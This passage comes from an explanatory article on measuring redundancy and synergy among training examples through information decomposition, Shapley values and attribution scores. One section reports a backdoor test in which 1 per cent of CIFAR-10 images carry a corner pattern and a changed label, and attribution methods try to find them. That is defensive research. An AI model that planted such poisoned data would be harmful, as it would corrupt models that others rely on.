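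| Blackwell order | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.31, 0, 0, 0.50 |
| Explicit formula of Lyu and colleagues | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.08, 0.23, 0.23, 0.27 |
| Common variable | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.31, 0.31, 0.19 |
| Specificity and ambiguity | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.56, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75 |
| Shared exclusions | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.42, 0.58, 0.58, 0.42 | 0.12, 0.19, 0.19, 0.31 |

The measures agree only on exact copies. The dispute over the premises is partly about what redundancy means. The coin tosses are independent, so in one sense they have nothing in common. But the model fails if either premise is missing, so either toss can provide the same information: that the model will fail. Researchers call this mechanistic redundancy because it comes from how the sources determine the target, not from any correlation between them.

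Liardi and colleagues argue that mechanistic redundancy is incompatible with accepting two rules together. The first is that two independent sources have no redundancy about a target that consists of both of them. The second is that adding detail to a target never reduces redundancy. The AND of two independent tosses contains less detail than the tosses themselves, so under both rules its redundancy must be zero. The optimised and Blackwell measures break the second rule. Under them, the tosses share 0.31 bits about whether the model answers, but none about the full outcome of the tosses, which determines whether it answers.

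Liardi and colleagues also describe two intuitions that lead to different measures. In one, the sources are partial observations of a target that already exists, and in the other, they jointly produce it. Documents about the mill fit the first intuition if the target is where the mill stands. The keep indicators fit the second, because the choice of documents produces the model's behaviour. Gomes and Figueiredo note that Kolchinsky's measure is based on the first intuition, with the sources as separate noisy signals from the target. For an XOR, this would allow combinations of sources and target that can never occur.

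### How the number of parts grows

With more than two sources, a part of the information may be available either from one source or from a combination of others. Suppose one document states which bank of the river the mill stands on, and two others contain premises that together imply it but separately provide no information about it. If no part is negative, the whole bit belongs to the part available either from the first document or from the other two together. The bit is redundant between the first document and the pair, but synergistic within the pair.

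Each part corresponds to a different list of the source combinations that are just sufficient to obtain it, and no combination on a list may contain another. Matthias and colleagues explain that for n sources, the number of such lists is the nth Dedekind number minus two, while there are only 2ⁿ − 1 equations.

| Sources | Parts | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
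| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |

Training data has far too many parts to calculate them all. Combinations of the same size never contain one another, so every possible list of equal-sized combinations is a separate part. Heidari and colleagues' reasoning task had 24 groups of training data. There are 2,704,156 ways to choose 12 of them, so the number of parts exceeds 2 to the power of 2,704,156, which has more than 800,000 digits. For a million separate examples, the exponent alone has about 301,000 digits.

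Treating a few large groups of documents as the sources avoids this growth, but it hides how documents within a group overlap or combine. If both copies of a fact are in the same group and no other group repeats it, the fact counts as that group's unique information.

### Properties that cannot hold together

Researchers have tried to settle on a measure by listing properties it should have. Three of these cause most of the difficulty. Non-negativity means that no part is below zero. Under the identity property, if the target consists of exactly the two sources, their redundancy equals I(X1;X2), so independent sources have none. Under the target chain rule, the redundancy about a pair (T1,T2) equals the redundancy about T1 plus the average redundancy about T2 given T1.

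| Measure | No negative parts | No redundancy between unrelated facts | Target chain rule | More than two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum specific information | yes | no | no | yes |
| Minimum rule | yes | no | no | yes |
| Optimised unique information | yes | yes | no | no |
| Blackwell order | no | yes | no | yes |
| Explicit formula of Lyu and colleagues | no | yes | no | no |
| Common variable | no | yes | no | yes |
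| Ince's measure | no | yes | no | yes |
| Specificity and ambiguity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Shared exclusions | no | no | yes | yes |

No row has "yes" in every column, and no measure could, because Rauh and colleagues proved in 2014 that non-negativity and the identity property conflict once there are three sources. Their example can be restated with documents. The first document states which bank of the river the mill is on, the second states which bank the church is on, and the third states whether the two buildings are on the same bank. A separate coin toss decides each building's bank, and the target is the content of all three documents.

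Each document provides 1 bit, but any two imply the third, so the total is only 2 bits. The sum of the three separate amounts therefore exceeds the total by 1 bit. In this difference, a part that three documents each provide counts +2, because it enters the sum three times and the total once. A part that exactly two provide counts +1, a part that only one provides counts 0, and a part that no single document provides counts −1. If no part is negative, the difference can be +1 only if some part that at least two documents provide is above zero, so some pair of documents must be redundant.

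The identity property rules this out. Any two of the documents are independent and together determine the third, so the target contains exactly the same information as the pair. By the identity property, the redundancy of each pair is therefore zero, which contradicts the previous step.

Matthias and colleagues found that this argument needs the identity property only for independent sources, which is a weaker assumption than Rauh and colleagues had made, and that the conflict exists for three or more sources. They also point out that the original proof assumed, without saying so, that rewriting the target in a different form doesn't change the redundancy. With two sources there is no conflict, and the optimised measure has all of these properties.

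Their main result does apply to two sources. Non-negativity and the target chain rule conflict if the order of the target's components doesn't matter. Suppose one document gives the bank of the river the mill is on and the other gives the bank the church is on, and the target is the mill's bank together with whether the two buildings are on the same bank.

- Take the mill's bank first. The document about the church provides nothing about it, so there is no redundancy. Given the mill's bank, the document about the mill has nothing more to add, so there is still none. The total is 0 bits.
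- Take the question of whether they share a bank first. Neither document alone provides anything about it, so there is no redundancy. Given the answer, each document determines the mill's bank, so they share a full bit. The total is 1 bit.

Matthias and colleagues show that the argument still holds if two weaker rules replace full non-negativity: redundancy is zero if either source is uninformative about the target, and it equals the target's whole entropy if each source determines the target on its own. Liardi and colleagues independently derived a similar result from Williams and Beer's original axioms. They conclude that an analyst who keeps these axioms cannot decompose a target with several components one component at a time, because the result depends on the order. So when a model learns many facts, the redundancy between two documents with respect to all the facts together does not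 necessarily equal the sum of their redundancies for each fact.

A further conflict appears when some sources are already known. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (Gutknecht, 2026) compares two ways of decomposing the information that the other sources add. One takes the full decomposition, discards the parts that the known sources provide and regroups the rest. The other calculates a new decomposition for each value of the known sources and averages the results. Someone who asks what two new documents add to an existing training set could reasonably choose either. Gutknecht proves that with three or more sources, every measure without negative parts makes the two methods disagree in some cases. The counterexample uses a source that provides no information about the target on its own but determines which of two other sources does.

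### Three ways to respond

One response is to accept negative parts. Matthias and colleagues argue that a negative part can make sense as misinformation, but that whoever proposes such a measure has to show what it means. They do this for the shared-exclusions measure, using XOR as the example. Suppose both inputs are 0, so the target is 0. Two observers who each see one input both know that at least one input is 0. That leaves three equally likely combinations, and the target is 0 in only one of them. Their shared knowledge lowers the probability of the right answer from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundant information is −0.585 bits. Each observer's remaining knowledge raises the probability back to 1/2, so each source has +0.585 bits of unique information. The explanation is coherent, but for training data it means that a document can have unique information about an answer even though, on its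 own, it provides no information about that answer.

A more radical response is to drop the requirement that the parts fit together into a whole. Kolchinsky defines redundancy separately from union information, the information available from at least one source, so the resulting parts need not add up to the total. Lyu and colleagues also abandon the usual system of parts for three or more sources, and another proposal, from cooperative game theory, merges some of the redundant parts. Matthias and colleagues object to giving up the equations. They argue that X2 either also provides what X1 provides or does not, so the redundancy R and the unique information U1 should add up to I(X1;T). If they don't, at least one of the two doesn't measure what its name suggests.

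Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, question that reasoning. They define information as the reduction in expected loss when someone moves from one state of knowledge to another. The unique contribution of a source then depends on whether someone observes it before or after the other source. They argue that the usual decomposition uses one number for both situations, and that this explains some of the disagreements and negative values. Their approach also allows losses other than the one behind Shannon's measure. The drawback is that a source no longer has a single amount of unique information.

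The remaining response is to choose a measure for the decision at hand. Timme and colleagues argued in 2012 that no single measure is correct without a clearly defined overall goal, and that each has its uses and limits. For web text full of near-duplicates, a small change in the data should not cause a large jump in R. This requirement counts against the common-variable measure and also, by Liardi and colleagues' classification, against Kolchinsky's and Ince's. For comparing two documents as alternative sources, the optimised and Blackwell measures have a clear meaning. If U2 is zero, the second document alone is no better than the first alone for any decision about the target.

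Under both of these measures, neither premise has any unique information, but the model can't answer if either is missing, so a lack of unique information is not a reason to delete a document. Deletion loses U1 + S, which is the same under every definition of redundancy. This loss is 0 bits for the copies, 1 bit for the unrelated facts and 0.5 bits for the premises in every row of the table of values.

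## Why the same decomposition can describe opposite effects of deletion

In the case of the two premises, the half-bit loss from deletion is an average over two situations. If the other premise is in the training set, removing this one makes the model lose the answer. If the other premise is missing, removing this one changes nothing because the model already fails. For two duplicate documents, removing one copy matters only when the other is missing. If a fair coin decides whether each document is included, the average loss is half a bit in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether deleting one document from the complete training set will make the model lose its answer.

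### Why relabelling hides the difference

Let OR stand for a behaviour that either of two examples suffices to teach, and AND for one that needs both.

| In the training set | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Both examples | succeeds | succeeds |
| Only one | succeeds | fails |
| Neither | fails | fails |

Swapping "in" with "out" and "succeeds" with "fails" turns the OR rule, "the model succeeds if either example is in", into "the model fails if either example is out", which is AND. With fair coins, in and out are equally likely, so the swap does not change any probability. All the measures of redundancy compared above use only the probabilities, so each must give OR and AND the same parts. Under the minimum rule, for instance, both have 0.31 redundant bits and 0.50 synergistic bits.

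Liardi and colleagues call this property equivalence-class invariance. Statisticians take it for granted, because renaming the outcomes of an experiment should not change its result. However, different mechanisms can produce the same distribution up to renaming, and any invariant measure then gives them the same result. Chicharro has proposed dropping the property because the meaning of the values matters. It clearly matters in deletion, because the developer starts with every document included.

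The 0.31 redundant bits therefore mean opposite things for AND and OR. For AND, the absence of either premise reveals failure, which is the mechanistic redundancy that *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) describes. The redundant bits for OR instead reflect that the presence of either copy reveals success.

The tie depends on the coins being fair. If each example is kept with probability 0.9, the removal score U1 + S is 0.42 bits for AND but only 0.05 bits for OR, because the other example is usually present. Synergy still exceeds redundancy in both cases because the keep indicators are independent, so we still can't tell from the sign of R − S which behaviour survives a deletion.

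Looking at one training set at a time also distinguishes cases that have the same decomposition but opposite effects of deletion. The pointwise co-information is i(z1;v) + i(z2;v) − i(z1,z2;v), where v is the outcome for that training set.

| In the training set | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Both examples | 0.415 | 0 |
| Only one | −0.585 | −0.585 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.415 |

Both columns average −0.19 bits, but the value for the complete training set is 0.415 bits for OR and 0 for AND. For OR, knowing that one copy is present raises the probability of success from 3/4 to 1, so the other copy adds nothing. For AND, learning that each premise is present doubles the probability of success, from 1/4 to 1/2 and then to 1, so each premise provides 1 bit and the pair provides 2.

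The value for AND is zero because pointwise information is a logarithm, so when factors multiply a probability, their contributions add. The zero does not mean that the premises work independently. For the complete training set, the shared-exclusions measure assigns OR 0.415 bits of redundancy and nothing else. It assigns AND 0.415 bits each of redundancy and synergy, plus 0.585 unique bits for each premise.

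### Scores for single examples

It is easier to separate the two behaviours by measuring performance directly. Write v(12) for the outcome with both examples, v(1) and v(2) for the outcomes with one, and v(none) for the outcome with neither. Counting a loss as a positive number gives:

| Quantity | Formula | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | v(1) − v(none) | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect | v(12) − v(2) | 0 | 1 |
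| Group effect | v(12) − v(none) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | average of effect alone and leave-one-out effect | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction | v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none) | −1 | +1 |

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint payoff among players by giving each their average contribution when the players join in random order. With two examples, each comes first half the time. The values always add up to the group effect, which is useful for dividing payment among data suppliers, but this also makes OR and AND look identical. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the general point for input features that individual Shapley values cannot reveal synergy or redundancy.

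*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) groups the Shapley value with other weighted averages of what an example adds to different subsets of the data, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset equal weight. Heidari and colleagues show that such scores can be computed from a single curve, which plots the expected effect of adding one example against the probability t that each other example is in the training set. The curve is 1 − t for OR and t for AND. It gives the effect of the example alone at t = 0, the Banzhaf value at t = 1/2, and the leave-one-out effect at t = 1. Its average over all t is the Shapley value.

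The two lines cross at t = 1/2, which is also the keep probability at which PID cannot distinguish the behaviours. Heidari and colleagues chose training subsets with this probability in their 24-group task. This caused no problem there because they fitted the outcome of each subset, which kept the information about which groups it included.

For two examples, the slope of the line is their interaction. When there are more, the curve can be flat even if the effects are not additive, because interactions of the same order can cancel. For instance, one document may be more useful alongside a second and less useful, by the same amount, alongside a third.

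Any method that gives each example a fixed score and adds up the scores assumes that deleting an example has the same effect no matter which others have been deleted. If each score is 1/2, the method correctly predicts a loss of 1 from deleting both examples. But it predicts a loss of 1/2 from deleting one, when the true loss is 0 for OR and 1 for AND.

### Four training runs

A developer can find out which case applies by training four models on the same background data, one with A added, one with B, one with both and one with neither. The developer can then calculate every quantity in the table of effects from the four results. The sign of the interaction alone can mislead, although *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) interprets a positive interaction as synergy and a negative one as redundancy.

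| Case | Neither | A | B | Both | Interaction | Deleting B from the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either teaches the behaviour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | changes nothing |
| B cancels A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | restores the behaviour |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | destroys the behaviour |
| Either prevents the behaviour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | changes nothing |

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) raises this problem for input features, where a negative interaction may mean that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. Training data can also have the second effect, for example if A teaches the model about the mill and B teaches it to refuse questions about the mill. The sign also flips if the developer measures loss instead of success, so two duplicates have a positive interaction. Reporting all four results (from training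 on neither set, A alone, B alone, and both) is safer than reporting the interaction alone.

The interaction also depends on the background. If the background contains a third copy of the fact, all four models succeed and the interaction is zero. *TN-SHAP-G* gives the formula for the Shapley interaction index, which is a weighted average of the interaction over all possible backgrounds. For three copies the index is −1/2, because backgrounds without the third copy carry half the weight and the interaction in them is −1. The background for predicting the effect of a deletion from an existing training set should be everything else in that set.

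If the four runs vary independently and by the same amount, the interaction has twice the standard deviation of a single run. Reducing it to that of one run takes four repetitions of each, or 16 runs in total. Heidari and colleagues used the same seed and initial weights for all runs, and in one experiment they trained on all 256 subsets of eight groups. They point out that this gives exact attributions for the chosen seed, but not the expected values over the randomness of training.

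A fixed training budget can also affect the comparison. In their setup, every run had the same number of steps, and about a fifth of each batch came from the selected groups, so the model trained less on each relation as more groups were selected. In a four-run test built this way, the run with only A would train on A more often than the run with both A and B, so two unrelated examples could look partly redundant.

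In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) looked for interactions among training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. Training a model on every subset of the images would take too much computation, so they fitted decision trees to the results from some subsets and extracted the interactions from the trees. The redundant groups contained very similar images. The synergistic groups contained images from different classes, which together shaped a boundary between classes that no single image could. These examples are for randomly selected test images, so they show that both kinds of interaction occur in an image classifier, but not how often.

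### The choice of scale

An interaction is a difference between differences, and its sign can depend on the scale used to measure the model's performance. Suppose each of two examples adds 2 to the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), whether or not the other is present. The interaction is then zero in log-odds, but in probability it depends on the model's initial probability of a correct answer.

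| Log-odds with neither, one, both | Probability | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4, −2, 0 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | +0.28 |
| −2, 0, 2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | −0.28 |

The same contributions look complementary when the model starts with little chance of answering correctly, and redundant when it starts at even odds.

Accuracy can turn this into an exact AND or OR. Suppose a model counts as correct whenever the right answer has a probability above one half, meaning log-odds above zero. Log-odds of −3, −1 and 1 with neither, one and both examples then give AND, while −1, 1 and 3 give OR. Deleting one example makes the model wrong in the AND case but not in the OR case. This difference doesn't show that the examples' contents complement each other in the AND case or duplicate each other in the OR case, because each example adds 2 to the log-odds in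 both.

A logarithmic scale can also hide a real dependence. Suppose an answer takes two independent steps, each with its own training example. Each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the model trained on its example and 10 per cent otherwise. The model then answers correctly with probability 0.81 if it trained on both examples, 0.09 if only one and 0.01 if neither. The interaction is +0.64 in probability but zero in log probability, even though the model rarely answers correctly without both examples. Heidari and colleagues measured the log probability of the correct final answer, whereas Butler and colleagues measured how far the correct class's score exceeded the highest wrong class's score, on a scale like log-odds. The sizes of their interactions are therefore not comparable.

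In some cases, the sign of the interaction between A and B stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the results. This happens when A has an effect only without B, as in exact OR, or only with B, as in exact AND. It also happens when adding B reverses the direction of A's effect. But if each example helps with or without the other, some order-preserving rescaling will reverse the sign. Accuracy is not a rescaling of this kind, because it gives a whole range of probabilities the same score.

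### Dividing information as a payoff

*Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) uses a version of the Shapley value to divide bits of information instead of performance. Its decomposition has no redundant part. With two sources, it gives one share to each source and one to the pair.

The calculation starts from a distribution in which the sources keep their true relation to each other but provide no information about the target. It then restores the true relation between one source and the target, then between the other source and the target, and finally among all three. Each step adds some information about the target, and the distribution never has more dependence than the restored relations require. The two sources can come in either order, but the pair always comes last, so each source's share is the average of what it adds in the two orders.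 No share is negative, even with more than two sources.

Suppose the model succeeds only when its training set contains both premises, and a separate fair coin flip decides whether each is included. The premise considered first adds 0.311 bits and the other adds 0.5, so each receives the average over the two orders, 0.406 bits. The pair receives nothing, because each premise's separate relation to success is enough to determine when the model succeeds. The model succeeds in a quarter of the training sets, and each premise is present whenever it does. Both premises are present together in only a quarter of the sets, so the model must succeed in exactly those sets.

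OR has the same shares as AND, because swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns one into the other. The method therefore does not distinguish a conclusion that needs both premises from one that needs only one of them, and a share of zero for the pair does not mean that either premise can be deleted without effect. It does distinguish XOR, where it assigns the whole bit to the pair. For a three-way AND, it assigns 0.181 bits to each source and none to any combination, a result that Ay and colleagues themselves call less intuitive.

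### Dividing causal effects

Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, replaces information with the effects of interventions. The causal power of a source is the largest difference in the expected outcome that someone can make by setting that source. As in the minimum rule, the redundant power of two sources is the smaller of their separate powers, and the other parts follow by subtraction. If each example is in the training set with probability p, the result is:

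| | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − p | 0 | p |
| AND | p | 0 | 1 − p |

The redundant part is the expected effect from Heidari and colleagues' curve, with t = p. At p = 1/2, OR and AND are again identical. At other values they differ, but the labels describe control over the outcome, not similarity of content. When p is close to 1, as it is for a developer who starts with nearly all the data, duplicates are almost entirely synergistic because changing the outcome requires removing both. The two premises are almost entirely redundant because removing either one changes the outcome. A developer who took "redundant" to mean "safe to delete" would therefore delete the premises and keep the duplicates, when one of the duplicates could have been deleted without changing the outcome.

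OR and AND tie because the largest difference is the same whether the intervention adds an example or removes one. Jansma argues that a causal decomposition has to use interventions and criticises *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024) for relying on observed probabilities. That objection does not explain the tie, because a coin flip determines which examples enter training, and under random assignment observed and interventional probabilities agree.

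A variant in Jansma's appendix restores the direction. It starts from the actual state of the sources and considers what switching some of them on would achieve. If the model fails with neither example, so that v(none) = 0, the definitions reduce to

redundant part = the smaller of v(1) and v(2)

synergistic part = v(12) − the larger of v(1) and v(2).

OR is now entirely redundant and AND entirely synergistic at any keep probability. The redundant part minus the synergistic part is v(1) + v(2) − v(12), which is the interaction with its sign reversed. This difference is analogous to co-information, but it measures performance instead of bits, and a developer can calculate it from the four training runs.

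Jansma applied the main method to logic gates, cellular automata, a chemical network and the words in prompts to a sentiment classifier, but not to training examples. The variant also keeps the weakness of the minimum rule. If two unrelated examples each raise a model's accuracy by 0.3, and together raise it from 0 to 0.6, the interaction is correctly zero, but the variant gives 0.3 of redundancy and 0.3 of synergy.

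## Measuring the information that an example adds to a trained model

A trained network has no randomness of its own, so measuring how many bits a training example added to it requires introducing some. Harutyunyan and colleagues add noise to the network's weights, while more recent work treats the network's predictions as uncertain.

### Information in the weights

Harutyunyan and colleagues compare two distributions of the trained weights, one from training on the whole dataset and the other from training with one example replaced by a random draw from the same source. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the first distribution's probabilities and the second's. The average of this divergence over datasets is the information that the weights carry about the example, given all the others.

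Drawing many replacements and retraining each time takes a lot of computation. The researchers therefore use the weights from training without the example as the second distribution. This gives an upper limit on the original quantity. In a toy problem with 80 data points, the limit was about 3.0 and the original quantity was about 1.3.

The comparison fails when training is deterministic. Each dataset then leads to a single set of weights, so each distribution is a single point. Unless the two points coincide, the first distribution puts all its probability where the second has none, and the ratio is infinite. An example that moves one weight by a billionth therefore gets the same score as one that changes every weight.

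To fix this, Harutyunyan and colleagues add Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ to the weights after training. The two points become two overlapping bell curves of the same shape, one centred on w, the weights with the example, and the other on w₋ᵢ, the weights without it. The KL divergence between them is

½ (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ),

in nats, where 1 nat is 1.44 bits. If there is only one weight, this is the squared change in the weight divided by twice the variance of the noise.

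Suppose a model's only weight is the average of ten surveyors' reports of the mill's height, and the noise added to that weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A report 1 metre above the average of the other nine moves the weight by 0.1 metres, so it scores 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits. A report 5 metres from that average scores 25 times as much, or 18 bits. Halving the standard deviation of the noise would quadruple both scores, so they mean little without a reason for the choice of noise. One option is to match the noise covariance, Σ, to the random variation of the training algorithm. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the score then equals the information for a continuous, random version of that algorithm.

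Harutyunyan and colleagues call their quantity unique information, but it conditions on all the other data, so in PID terms it is an upper bound on U1 + S for the noisy weights. Here U1 is the example's unique information and S is its synergy with the other data. They describe common and synergistic information between examples as an open challenge.

### Information in the predictions

Some changes to a network's weights barely affect its outputs, so Harutyunyan and colleagues define a second score by adding noise of variance σ² to the outputs instead of the weights. This prediction score equals the average squared change in the outputs on new inputs, divided by 2σ². It is more relevant for studying the network's behaviour, while the weight score is more relevant for studying what an attacker could extract from the weights.

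Both scores require the weights or outputs that training would produce without each example. To avoid retraining, the researchers replaced the network with a linear approximation around its initial weights, for which the result of training has an exact formula. They checked the approximation by retraining networks on 1,000 images with and without each image. For pretrained networks without weight decay (a penalty on moving the weights), the correlation between estimated and actual changes was at least 0.87 for both weights and predictions. For a small convolutional network trained from scratch, it was 0.19 for weights and 0.03 for predictions. Influence functions, the usual baseline, did better on that network but worse on the pretrained ones, and they took about 30 times as long. These results support using the linear approximation for fine-tuning more than for pretraining.

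The scores also depend on the training run. Prediction scores from two pretrained architectures, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, had a correlation of about 0.45. The correlation was about 0.36 when only the initial weights of a network's final layer changed.

To test whether low-scoring examples can be dropped, the researchers pruned a set of 1,000 handwritten fours and nines. Removing the lowest-scoring images had little effect on test error. When they removed many images, taking out 5 per cent at a time and recomputing the scores after each step worked much better than ranking the images once. This would be expected if the set contained near-copies, since a single ranking can discard all of them. Past 80 per cent, removing the least informative images did more damage than removing the most informative ones. The few images left after removing the least informative included outliers, while those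 left after removing the most informative were mostly typical.

In one test, researchers gave wrong labels to 10 per cent of the examples in three image datasets, each with 1,000 examples. The mislabelled images scored much higher on average than the others because their labels conflicted with the rest of the data. Rare examples can also score highly. In a class of pets with 4,000 dogs and 200 cats, the cats scored higher on average than the dogs. A developer therefore can't tell from a high score alone whether an example is valuable or mislabelled.

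### Information loss and information gain

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score whole subsets of the training data, and they do so for one test input, or query, at a time. Let T be the model's output on the query, X1 the labels of the examples in the subset and X2 the labels of all the other training examples. The two scores are

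information loss = H(T|X2) − H(T|X1,X2)

information gain = H(T) − H(T|X1).

Loss is the increase in uncertainty about the output when a subset of the training data is withheld. Gain is the decrease in that uncertainty when the model trains only on the subset.

A trained network gives one definite output for each input, so these entropies are meaningful only for a stand-in whose outputs are uncertain. Tailor and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which treats the outputs for all inputs as jointly normal. The covariance k(x,q) between the outputs for two inputs x and q is the inner product of the outputs' gradients, which describe how each output would respond to small changes in the weights. If two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, the label of one input is informative about the output for the other. Each label equals the output plus noise with variance σ². Both scores then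 reduce to half the logarithm of a ratio between two variances of T.

These variances depend on which inputs are in the training set but not on their labels. The surveyor whose measurement is off by 5 metres would reduce the uncertainty about the mill's height exactly as much as any other surveyor. A wrong label therefore does not raise an example's score, whereas it does in Harutyunyan and colleagues' method.

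Since the variances are the same for all possible labels, the scores are also ordinary mutual informations, with no further averaging needed. Gain is I(X1;T), or U1 + R, and loss is I(X1;T|X2), or U1 + S. Hence

gain − loss = R − S.

This is the co-information of the subset and the remaining data.

To see how the noise affects this difference, suppose T has variance 1 and the training set is 50 copies of the query, each with its own label noise. The table gives the calculated scores in bits.

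| Noise variance | Gain, one copy | Loss, one copy | Gain, all 50 | 50 × gain of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.014 | 2.84 | 25.0 |
| 100 | 0.0072 | 0.0048 | 0.292 | 0.359 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000721 | 0.0000718 | 0.00360 | 0.00361 |

With little noise, one copy is informative alone but almost worthless when the other 49 are present, so redundancy dominates. With a lot of noise, even 50 copies leave T almost as uncertain as before. Each new copy then adds nearly as much as the first, and gain and loss agree. Tailor and colleagues prove in general that, for a subset of fixed size, both scores approach

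Σ k(x,q)² / (2 k(q,q) σ²)

as the noise grows, where q is the query and the sum runs over the examples x in the subset. What remains of the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/σ⁴.

They use this result to justify replacing loss with gain, which takes less compute because it does not involve the rest of the training data. However, the shared formula is a sum of separate scores for each example. When the noise is high enough for gain to replace loss, both scores count duplicates nearly in full. Tailor and colleagues criticise additive methods for this double counting.

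### Choosing subsets greedily

There are too many subsets to score them all, so Tailor and colleagues build one up by repeatedly adding the example with the largest gain. This is the example with the highest value of

(covariance with T)² / (σ² + variance of the example's own output),

where both the covariance and the variance take account of the examples already chosen. Once the subset contains one copy of an example, the covariance between another copy and T falls, which steers the search towards different examples. For large datasets, the researchers compress the gradients to a few thousand numbers and drop the second term of the denominator. Each step then becomes a similarity search, which a vector database can do quickly, but the method overstates the value of examples whose own outputs are very uncertain.

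The first of their three tests was deletion. For each of 100 correctly classified test images, they removed a chosen subset of training examples from the same class, retrained the network and checked whether it now misclassified the image. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, removing the examples chosen by the information scores caused more errors than removing those chosen by any baseline, at every subset size. On CIFAR-10, the lead over the best baseline was small. In a similar test on a text task with the language model BERT, influence functions did better for small subsets, and the information scores matched them for larger ones.

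The second test used a backdoor. The researchers added a small pattern to the corner of 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, 50 from each class, and changed their labels to the next class. The network learned to misclassify images with the pattern. For each test image with the pattern, the methods had to find the 50 training images responsible.

| Method | Share of the 50 in the top 50 |
|---|---|
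| Information loss | 1.000 |
| Similarity of internal features | 0.985 |
| Information gain | 0.974 |
| Influence functions | 0.058 |
| Random choice | 0.011 |

The information scores were far better than influence functions here, but a simple similarity search did almost as well.

The third test was to choose a coreset, a small training set that gives good accuracy on its own. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, information gain reached 35.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 30.8 for random choice and 23.2 for influence functions. With 1,000 images, gain reached 44.2 per cent and random choice 40.8. The baselines did worse partly because they picked too many images from some classes. Forcing them to balance the classes helped a lot, but they stayed below information gain. Information loss was much weaker than gain on this task. The decomposition suggests that this is because a coreset has to work without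 the remaining data, so it needs the redundant information R, which gain includes and loss leaves out.

### Does information gain have diminishing returns?

A score is submodular, or has diminishing returns, if adding an example to a small set always increases the score by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Tailor and colleagues state without proof that information gain is submodular. They conclude that the greedy method has the usual guarantee of reaching at least 63 per cent of the best possible gain.

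The two documents about the mill's height show that this is not true in general. The document about the ground, y2, provides no information about the building's height f on its own but provides 0.85 bits once y1 is known, so the returns increase. The example also fits the Gaussian-process model, with f and the height of the ground as the two weights of a linear model and f as the output for the query.

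The guarantee also fails. Suppose the errors in y1 and y2 have a variance of 0.01, and two other documents report the building's height directly, with independent errors of variance 1. (The Gaussian process gives all labels the same noise, but an example with a small gradient acts like one with a noisy label.) The best two documents to choose are y1 and y2.

| Documents | Information about the building's height |
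|---|---|
| y1 | 0.496 bits |
| One plain report | 0.500 bits |
| One plain report and y1 | 0.790 bits |
| Both plain reports | 0.792 bits |
| y1 and y2 | 2.840 bits |

The greedy method takes a plain report first because it is slightly better than y1, then takes the other plain report for the same reason. It ends with 28 per cent of the best possible gain, well below 63 per cent. Smaller errors in y1 and y2 would reduce this share further.

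Krause and Guestrin's proof of diminishing returns (submodularity) requires observations that are independent given the target, so it does not apply here. In a Gaussian process, the labels are independent given all the weights, but not given the output for one query. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) makes the same distinction, noting that expected information gain is submodular for parameters but usually not for predictions. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) proves submodularity when the target includes the outputs for all the candidate examples, which a single query does not. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) shows that submodularity can fail even when the target is the sum of the available normal variables plus noise.

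Statisticians call a variable like y2 a suppressor. It doesn't predict the target by itself, but it improves the prediction by accounting for irrelevant variation in another variable. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) states the condition that rules out suppressors, which is that learning one variable must never strengthen the correlation between another variable and the target. In the original example, where the errors have a variance of 0.1, the correlation between y2 and the building's height is 0 at first and −0.83 once y1 is known.

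Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, offer a weaker guarantee for data with suppressors. They divide the sum of the gains from adding several variables separately by the gain from adding them together. The smallest value of this ratio, γ, is at least 1 if the score is submodular. Even if it is not, the greedy method achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best result. Das and Kempe prove this for the share of variance that a linear regression explains, and Bingham uses the same guarantee for information when all variables cost the same. For y1 and y2 with errors of variance 0.1, the separate gains add up to 0.47 bits and the joint gain is 1.32 bits, so γ is 0.35 and the greedy method achieves at least 30 per cent of the best result.

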